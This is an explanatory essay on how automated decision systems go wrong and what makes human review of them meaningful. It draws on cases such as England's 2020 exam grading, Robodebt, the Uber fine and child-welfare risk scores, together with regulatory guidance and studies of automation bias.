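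The third bug also shows how hard it can be to assign responsibility. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were running.

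Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software never malfunctions in the way a worn-out machine does. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes code that adds them, the program correctly computes the sum, and the error lies in the design. They would attribute a failure like Anthropic's third bug to the compiler, and so to its designers. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this assumes software completely fixes the behaviour of the machine it runs on. They argue that in complex systems there is generally no single answer to what failed or who could have foreseen it. The history of the workaround fits De Haas and Houkes's view better, since the failure depended on both the compiler and the decision to remove the protection against it.

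A second wave of complaints, in March and April 2026, had more varied sources. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It later called this the wrong trade-off, so the fault was in the target.
- On 26 March it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A coding fault deleted it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. The change had passed code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests.
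- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep replies short. The instruction worked as written but lowered the results on one evaluation by 3%.

Users could not tell these sources apart from the answers alone. The coding fault also shows that unit tests find only the breaches their authors thought to test for, a limit unrelated to learned models.

### Fixed rules applied as designed

A system can make wrong decisions even when it has no software fault and uses no learned model. England's exam grades in 2020 came from a fixed formula. The government cancelled that summer's exams on 18 March because of COVID-19, as the exams regulator Ofqual explains in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*. Students would instead receive a grade based on what they would most likely have achieved.

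Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger groups, the formula used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. In outline, it set the share of a school's students who would get a particular grade at

*C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

where *C* is the share who got that grade at the school in earlier years. The terms *q* and *p* are the shares that national patterns would predict from the previous exam results of this year's students and of the earlier ones. The term *r* is the proportion of this year's students with previous results on record.

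Suppose a school has 20 students in a subject and *r* is 0.8. For the top grade, *C* is 10%, *q* is 15% and *p* is 10%. The formula gives the top grade to 14% of the students, or about three, so the student ranked fourth gets a lower grade, however good their work was.

According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds were disproportionately affected. The lower grades were not caused by a calculation error. Exam boards had to follow Ofqual's *Requirements for the calculation of results in summer 2020* (2020) for each result they issued, and an external advisory group had no power to alter the algorithm.

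The 40% is not an error rate either, because some of the reductions probably corrected generous predictions. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than grades in previous years. Since nobody sat the exams, nobody can count how many students got the wrong grade. The main fault was the rule, which limited a student's grade by the past results of others at the same school. The eventual solution was to change the rule so that students received the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher (*Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

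Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used an even simpler rule to look for overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight. When the scheme had no fortnightly figures, it took the person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and, for the other half, earned nothing and claimed a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. They were entitled to all 13 payments they received. But the system averages their income over the whole year to $1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle them to only $50, so it calculates an overpayment of 13 × $450, or $5,850.

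A unit test checking that $26,000 divided by 26 equals $1,000 would have passed. The program met its specification, but the specification conflicted with the law. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it began refunding hundreds of thousands of debts.

### Statistical accuracy and the accuracy of personal data

The ICO's guidance distinguishes accuracy in UK data protection law from statistical accuracy in machine learning. The law's accuracy principle requires an organisation to take all reasonable steps to ensure that personal data are not "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Statistical accuracy is how often a system's answers match the correct labels in test data.

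A prediction about someone is personal data, but it can satisfy the accuracy principle without coming true. The ICO treats such outputs as statistically informed guesses and asks organisations to label them that way in their records. Recording "will default" would present a guess as a fact, but an entry of "estimated risk of default: 35%" can be accurate even if the applicant would have repaid.

Statistical accuracy matters legally mainly through the principle of fairness. The ICO expects a system to be accurate enough for its purpose, though it does not require every inference to be correct. It also expects organisations to consider how a wrong inference could affect a person.

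A lender can therefore wrong an applicant even if its model is accurate enough overall. Suppose a clerk records that an applicant spends 60% of their income on debt payments, when the true figure is 20%. The simple logistic model predicts a risk of 35% instead of 10%, and the lender declines the loan. The mistake adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the month's error rate, but the applicant has lost a loan because of it. They can ask the lender to correct the record, and a new score would lead to approval.

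Another applicant may have a correct record and a well-calibrated score of 20%, and still be one of the 900 people the lender declines each month who would have repaid. This applicant has no false fact to correct, but the ICO notes that a person can ask for extra information to be added to their record, such as savings the application form did not cover, to counter a wrong inference. Even so, the applicant cannot prove that they would have repaid a loan they never received.

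The exam grades and Robodebt differ in the same way. A calculated grade was a guess about an exam that never took place. UK law did not apply to Robodebt, but saying that someone earned $1,000 in a fortnight when they earned nothing is a false statement of fact, and a payslip or bank statement could disprove it.

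## What makes human review meaningful

A payslip that shows a decision was wrong helps only if it reaches someone who can change the decision. Human review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change a wrong decision, and enough independence to use that authority. Each condition is necessary. For example, a reviewer who has ten minutes per case still can't correct a decision if the screen has no option to reject the output.

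### The conditions, and reviews that lacked them

A reviewer who has only the information the model used can rarely improve on its decisions. A loan officer who has only the form and the score, for example, cannot tell which of the lender's 1,000 applicants with irregular incomes have savings without phoning them to ask. Knowing this was worth up to 250 units a month, so the calls can pay for themselves if each costs less than a quarter of a unit.

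*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives examples of what extra information can reveal. A misplaced comma can make an amount look like fraud, and an address field may be blank because the person's address is protected. An algorithm may flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who sees only a risk score of 0.5, with no explanation and nothing to compare it with, would miss all of these.

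A competent reviewer needs to be able to make the decision without the system and to know roughly how the system reaches its outputs. Suppose a lender declines applicants whose risk of default is above 17%, and a loan officer approves one with a 30% risk because the applicant will probably repay. The officer is right about the odds of repayment but has misunderstood why the threshold is 17% and not 50%.

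The EDPS describes a similar gap in the Basque Country, where police and judges use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. Many reportedly lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. When no one person understands both the decision and the algorithm, the Dutch authority suggests a team that combines experts in each.

Reviewers need enough time for each case. This is easy to overlook, although the time available is easy to calculate. Two reviewers who each spend 140 hours a month on cases would have ten and a half minutes per case if they reviewed only the lender's 1,600 declined applicants, and about 100 seconds if they reviewed all 10,000 applicants. The Dutch authority sets no minimum because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns that daily quotas can leave reviewers too little time. It gives social media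 moderators as an example of people who look like decision-makers but have little real influence, because they often have only seconds to judge a post that an algorithm has flagged.

Reviewers may have formal authority to override a system and still be unable to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Smaller obstacles can also stop a reviewer from stepping in. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to correct the system.

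A reviewer's independence depends on whose interests they serve. Staff who processed Robodebt notices had the power to check them, but the EDPS reports that many did not do so properly because management set targets for the number of notices. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer whose bonus depends on keeping defaults low has a reason to confirm every decline, no matter how much time and information the lender provides.

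### How regulators define the term

The EDPS distinguishes "meaningful" oversight from "effective" oversight. Oversight is meaningful if a person's active involvement is more than a formality and improves the quality of the system's decisions. It is effective if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The two overlap because both depend partly on results.

According to *Meaningful human involvement* by the ICO, the UK regulator, a reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Review does not count as meaningful if the reviewer merely applies the system's output without considering whether it is appropriate.

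These definitions can give different answers. Suppose the lender's reviewers meet every condition and overturn 300 of the 1,600 declines, and 200 of those applicants repay while 100 default. The reviewers do better than chance, since only 33% of the applicants they approve default, compared with 44% of all declined applicants who would have. Total errors fall from 1,200 to 1,100. But the lender gains 200 units from the good loans and loses 500 on the bad ones, leaving it 300 units worse off.

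The ICO would presumably call this review meaningful, because the reviewers had real influence and used it. It is doubtful that the review meets the EDPS's standard, at least if quality is measured by cost. Reviewers would save the lender money only if fewer than 17% of the people they approved defaulted, which is the same break-even point as for the model. Good working conditions make it possible for reviewers to achieve this but don't guarantee that they will.

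The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment for EU institutions and has no formal status as a test of compliance. Under the checklist, reviewers should have a maximum workload per shift, no other tasks during review, and the power to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. High-stakes decisions should have more than one independent reviewer and a procedure for settling disagreements.

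The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, puts more weight on independence. Organisations should show in job descriptions and reporting lines that reviewers can influence senior management. Organisations should also be able to reopen decisions if a reviewer proves unreliable. The ICO uses "human review" to mean both testing the system and checking individual cases, so it also asks organisations to document the sampling method, target accuracy and tolerance for error.

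The Dutch Data Protection Authority's guidance, published in its final version in July 2025, offers questions rather than requirements, such as whether reviewers can correct the data and how many cases they assess each day. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists training and the monitoring of override rates among its recommendations.

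### Review before a decision, on appeal and afterwards

A reviewer who acts before a decision takes effect can prevent the harm. The EDPS considers this the most consequential form of oversight. It is also the only form that can keep a decision from legally counting as solely automated.

Review on appeal can only catch errors that someone complains about. The lender declines 900 good applicants each month. If 5% of them appeal and the reviewer corrects two thirds of those cases, 30 people get a loan and 870 still don't. The 300 approved applicants who will default have no reason to appeal, so the review misses those errors. Many people also don't know they can ask for a review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five residents didn't know about their right to human intervention.

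A sample audit examines past decisions to find out how well the system and its reviewers work. It can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people, but usually too late to help those in the sample, and the EDPS points out that people outside the sample may have no immediate remedy. A lender that audits 10% of its decisions cannot claim on that basis that a person reviewed the other 90%.

### The law in December 2026

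Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. If an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention afterwards.

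A decision can count as automated under Article 22 even when a person makes it. According to a summary published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the EU's highest court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, that this happens when the decision on an application depends mainly on an automated probability score. A lender whose staff almost always follow the score therefore risks breaching Article 22.

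In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions that allow automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let an organisation fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

The UK relaxed its rules on solely automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026) explains that organisations may now make such decisions in more circumstances, except where they use special category data, such as health records.

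In return, they must provide the safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in the chapter *Rights of the data subject*. They must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

The ICO published its draft interpretation of these articles, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May and that the ICO had promised final guidance for the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, which suggests the draft had not been finalised.

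Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, which gives it more weight than ordinary guidance.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, though the Act sets no numerical minimum. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is.

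Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both articles were to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A lender has to check the current consolidated text to know which date applies.

| Rule | A person's involvement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required before significant decisions, unless an exception applies | No required level |
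| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Available on request after a significant automated decision | No required level |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system must allow people to monitor, override and stop it | No required level |
| AI Act, Article 15 | None | Appropriate to the purpose and stated in the instructions |

Data protection law also addresses accuracy outside Article 22, through the duty to keep personal data factually correct and the principle of fairness. A lender cannot meet those duties by showing that a person reviewed each case, and using an accurate model does not exempt the lender from Article 22.

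### Rejected job applicants

A single recruitment process can include both meaningful and empty review. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* reports that the ICO based its findings on a study of more than 30 employers, published in March 2026. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. However, the ICO found evidence that many decisions were solely automated in practice.

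In the ICO's case study, a tool rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject the candidates. Candidates for the same job may therefore get anything from a full human review to none, depending on their rating.

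Which files the manager reads also determines which errors they can find. Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are suitable, and the tool marks 20 candidates green, of whom 12 are suitable. A manager who reviews only the green candidates and judges them all correctly will reject the eight unsuitable ones. But the eight suitable candidates whom the tool marked red will stay rejected, because nobody reads their files.

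The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in every candidate's decision, or accept that some decisions are automated and provide the Article 22C safeguards. Designing the tool or choosing its weights does not count as meaningful involvement, because it happens before any candidate applies.

### A reviewer who always agrees

Reviewers who constantly agree with a system may be rubber-stamping its output, but agreement alone does not prove this. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect justified trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about how independently the officers judged.

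What a reviewer's complete agreement with the model shows depends on the number of cases. Suppose a careful reviewer would find a decisive reason to overturn 2% of the lender's declines. There is still about a 13% chance that the reviewer would agree with all of the first 100 declines (0.98 to the power of 100). Over a month's 1,600 declines, the reviewer should overturn about 32, and agreeing with all of them would be practically impossible.

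That calculation assumes the reviewer has information the model lacks. Even an excellent reviewer who sees only the application form and a well-calibrated score may have no good reason to disagree with the model. If that reviewer always agrees, the lender has designed a review that could not change anything, and replacing the reviewer would not help.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is meaningful either, because a reviewer could be reversing decisions at random. The Dutch authority suggests asking reviewers to decide some cases before they see the output and comparing the two sets of answers. Override logs and planted test cases can provide further evidence. Legally, the Dutch authority and the ICO both look for a reviewer who considers each case and can depart from the output when necessary. Neither sets a quota of disagreements.

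### The Uber fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the ride-hailing company Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

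Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. According to the data protection authority, it also permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while deactivated. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and breached the GDPR, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. *Automated decisions* (2026), from CNIL, the French data protection authority, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has since ended the practices.

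Uber disputes part of this account. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) quotes a spokesperson who strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. Uber said its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It also said few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and as of 8 October no court had given a final ruling.

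The two sides therefore disagree about whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations. For temporary suspensions, Uber relies partly on drivers' opportunity to object, which is review on appeal. A driver who wins an appeal after a week has still lost a week's income from the platform. The case does not settle how thorough a review has to be, because the authority found that no review had taken place.

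The lack of human involvement would have been the same breach even if every flag had been correct. Some of the drivers Uber's systems flagged for taking detours to inflate fares may well have done so.

### Lawful decisions that are wrong

A decision can also pass the legal test and still be wrong. Suppose 100 declined applicants each have a true default risk of 20%, just above the lender's threshold. A reviewer who has every advantage but can't learn anything more about them should confirm all 100 declines, even though about 80 of the applicants would have repaid.

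Reviewers can also miss a change that affects many cases slightly. In the month of concept drift, the share of declined applicants who would have defaulted falls from 44% to 31%, but reviewers can't see this in any single file. They can spend ten minutes on every application and apply the lender's policy faithfully while the policy relies on a pattern that no longer holds.

Reviewers may have full authority over individual cases but none over a faulty rule that applies to all of them. An official who checked a Robodebt calculation against the scheme's instructions would have confirmed a debt that had no legal basis. The EDPS proposes that reviewers should be able to halt the whole system, which would address this problem if they recognise that the rule is faulty.

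The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a poor system. A system that needs frequent intervention to work properly should not be used until its developers have fixed it. By that standard, a lender whose reviewers have to overturn hundreds of declines a month has a reason to repair the model, even if each review is meaningful.

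## Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

For human review to work, a wrong decision has to reach a reviewer, who has to recognise that it is wrong and change it, without spoiling too many right decisions. The legal conditions for meaningful review give reviewers the means to do this, but are not evidence of how often reviewers succeed.

### The chain at the lender

In the month of concept drift, the lender's model makes 1,600 errors. It declines 1,100 applicants who would have repaid and approves 500 who will default. Suppose reviewers see only the declined applications. They recognise 60% of the wrong declines and change 80% of those they recognise. They also overturn 10% of the 500 correct declines.

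| Step | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the model | 1,600 |
| Wrong decisions that reach a reviewer | 1,100 |
| Wrong decisions that the reviewer recognises | 660 |
| Wrong decisions that the reviewer changes | 528 |
| Right declines that the reviewer overturns | 50 |
| Errors after review (1,600 − 528 + 50) | 1,122 |

Reviewers recognise 60% of the wrong declines, but review removes 30% of all errors. Of the 1,122 errors that remain, 500 are wrong approvals that no reviewer saw, so even perfect reviewers would not correct them.

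The cost of the errors falls from 3,600 units to 3,322, because 528 good loans bring in 528 units and 50 new defaults lose 250. This assumes that the reviewers overturn 10% of the correct declines. If they overturn more than about 21%, the saving disappears.

These rates are invented, and 60% is probably generous. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that people can usually tell when a program has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which students will succeed or which defendants will appear in court. A loan officer has the same difficulty, since nothing in the file shows whether the applicant will repay.

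### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which showed staff wrong scores because of a coding error. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener listens to the caller, looks up the family's records and decides whether the county should investigate.

Since August 2016 the tool has given screeners a score from 1 to 20 for each case. Two models use welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records to estimate the chance that a child will be removed from home and the chance of another call about the child. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case. If the removal score is 18 or more, the case is flagged, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

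The fault was in the live database queries, which wrongly returned zero for some inputs. The displayed score was usually right or nearly right. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that wrong scores were mostly too low. Screeners did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019.

De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with what screeners had seen in 11,802 cases. Screeners sent cases with similar displayed scores to investigation at different rates depending on whether the scores were correct, so they were not relying only on the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% to investigation when the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others.

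The investigations suggest that these decisions were good. Social workers who visited the families decided that more than half of the underestimated cases in that range needed services, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners also paid attention to the tool, as cases that deserved a flag went to investigation 58% of the time before it arrived and 71% afterwards.

Researchers divide the mistakes caused by automation bias into two kinds. An omission error is a failure to act because the system raised no alarm, such as closing a serious case because its score was low. A commission error is an action taken on a false alarm, such as investigating a family only because the tool wrongly flagged it. The Allegheny screeners avoided many omission errors, but the evidence on commission errors is weaker. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those with a mistaken flag. Fogliato, De-Arteaga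 and Chouldechova counted only 41 mistaken flags in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up with the same main title as the earlier paper, so chance alone could explain the gap of nine percentage points.

The follow-up also examined a weakness in the comparison. The errors were not random, and Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict their size from the characteristics of the case. Inputs that wrongly read zero could distort the score more for a family with a long history than for a family with none. Cases with scores that were too low may therefore have sounded worse on the phone for reasons unrelated to the score.

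To allow for this, Fogliato and colleagues compared cases with the same correct score and adjusted for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds of an investigation were still 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. If screeners had only recognized the error and corrected for it, the odds would have been equal. The investigated cases also had 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened investigation, so they were probably more serious than even the correct score indicated. The screeners had judged the families' situations well, which is different from noticing that a score was wrong.

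Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 14,475 cases and found the same imbalance between the two kinds of error. With the displayed score and the details of the case held constant, screeners were 12 percentage points more likely to investigate if the score was too low, but only about 4 points less likely if it was too high. A screener who fears missing an abused child has much more reason to disregard a low score than a high one.

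Judges in Maryland showed the opposite pattern when clerical mistakes led to wrong sentencing recommendations. According to Fogliato and colleagues, an earlier study found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low. People catch errors in one direction better than in the other, and which errors they miss seems to depend on the job.

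### What the screeners knew that the model did not

The Allegheny screeners had good conditions for review. They heard the caller, while the model used only administrative records. They could also open the county's data system, which still held the correct values for the inputs the tool read as zero. A call took 25 to 35 minutes on average, including the report. Many screeners had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a case without it.

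They also saw every case the tool scored. If the county had shown them only the high-scoring cases, as the lender shows its reviewers only declined applications, they could not have caught any case that the tool had scored far too low.

The tool showed only a score, without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation could have either helped or hindered screeners in catching errors. A screener who saw "previous cases: 0" for a well-known family might have discovered the fault. But a neat list of inputs might also have convinced screeners they didn't need to open the original records.

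Nobody can tell from past data which of these conditions mattered most, because the county did not vary them. No ethics board would allow researchers to test this by showing false scores for real children.

### Scores that staff explained away in Colorado

Staff who depart from a score may have noticed an error, or they may prefer their own opinion. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) could examine the difference in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* because they had transcripts of what staff said. Officials in Douglas County, Colorado, videotaped 52 meetings for the study but properly saved only 41 recordings. In those 41 meetings, teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment.

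The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams discussed the case and reached a view before looking at the score. They spent about 12 minutes on each report.

In the transcripts, a high score changed the decision in only two cases. The scores were 16 and 20, and in both cases the team had planned to take no further action. Across all scored reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision to investigate.

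Teams accepted without question the scores that matched their own view. They found scores near the middle of the scale uninformative, and one caseworker called them "useless". When a score contradicted their view, they usually looked for a flaw in the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old records or to particular risks such as alcohol, and that it lacked context.

Some of these arguments were sound. The tool did not use the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a parent had recently stopped taking medication. Others rested on a misunderstanding. One caseworker explained a low score by saying that the family's only record was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they had not read the materials.

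Eiermann and colleagues did not measure whether the teams or the scores were right more often. The study covers one county soon after the tool was introduced, and the staff knew that researchers would study the recordings. Still, it shows why frequent disagreement with the scores is poor evidence that reviewers recognize wrong ones. A team that always keeps its first opinion will reject every score that differs from it, whether the score is right or wrong.

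### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can measure more directly whether reviewers notice errors, because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each image and told the radiologists that it came from an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

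The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists dropped from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong.

Reviewers also notice some types of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The screen always showed the correct answer in a table, along with the rules for reading it. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to apply the rules to find. By the same pattern, a loan officer would spot a mistyped income more often than an income that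 the lender's rules should have excluded.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those with a favourable view of it and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. This may be because the bonus was small, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that people can't apply a rule they don't understand, however much they are paid.

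In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer.

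In the easier rounds with algorithmic advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those rates cover all such trials, but the advice was wrong in only about half of them. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference, though they did not test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77% of aircraft correctly in practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjustment took practice scores into account, but people who are guessing have little evidence of their own to weigh against the advice.

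The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include every easier round with algorithmic advice. Participants who were right from the start and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed would then count as having rejected its advice. The study counts 1,592 trials, close to the 1,560 expected if all such rounds were included (702 people, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of algorithmic advice).

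*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly, or experts on tasks unlike their own work. The bias was much weaker in studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own job. All four studies without automation bias used this design.

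This is a reason not to apply the results of Beck and colleagues directly to loan officers. But the mammography experiment tested radiologists on a task close to their daily work, and the effect was still large, so realistic tasks and expertise do not remove the problem. Lending decisions also depend on predictions about the future, for which people rely on AI more than they do for questions they can answer from the data they have, as Ziadeh and Knoche note.

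### Reviewers who could not tell a fair system from a biased one

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a European Commission experiment that tested whether lending and recruitment professionals recognised a different kind of fault, discrimination. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one, and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Participants may have treated the two systems alike because they paid little attention to either, not because they trusted both. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team behind the study, describes overseers who largely ignored the advice.

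Discrimination is also hard to recognise one case at a time. If a biased system recommends declining an applicant whose risk is close to the lender's threshold, the recommendation looks reasonable on its own. The bias shows only when someone compares many applicants with similar finances and finds that the system declines one group more often.

### Why people miss rare errors

A reviewer who rarely finds an error has good reason to expect the next output to be right. Suppose we score how suspicious the reviewer is of each output, and right outputs average 0 while wrong ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups' scores overlap, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold and reject every output that scores above it.

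If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold for flagging an output that gives the fewest mistakes is 1 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/2. The threshold rises as errors become rarer, because a larger share of the suspicious-looking outputs are then right.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best bar | Wrong outputs missed | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
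| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The reviewers in the first and last rows are equally perceptive, and neither is lazy. Among 1,000 outputs with ten errors, a reviewer who keeps the bar at 1.0 would catch about eight errors but reject 157 correct outputs. With the bar at 3.3, the reviewer would catch only one error and reject hardly any correct outputs. A lower bar makes sense if a missed error does far more harm than a needless rejection, but the reviewer must then accept many false alarms.

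Laboratory results are similar. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera with a similar result for automated advice. People made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

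A better model can therefore make its reviewers less effective. If the share of wrong outputs falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer in the table goes from missing 54 of the 100 errors in every 1,000 outputs to missing nine of the 10. The people affected are still better off, but almost all of the improvement comes from the model.

The lender's approvals have this problem, but its declines do not, because more than half of the declines are wrong even before the drift. If reviewers also checked the 8,400 approved applications, they would come across one future defaulter in every 28 files before the drift and one in every 17 after it. At ten minutes a file, that would be almost five hours of review per defaulter before the drift, and reviewers would still have to recognise each one.

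### What happens to skill

Reviewers who seldom decide without help can also lose the ability to recognise errors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the fall.

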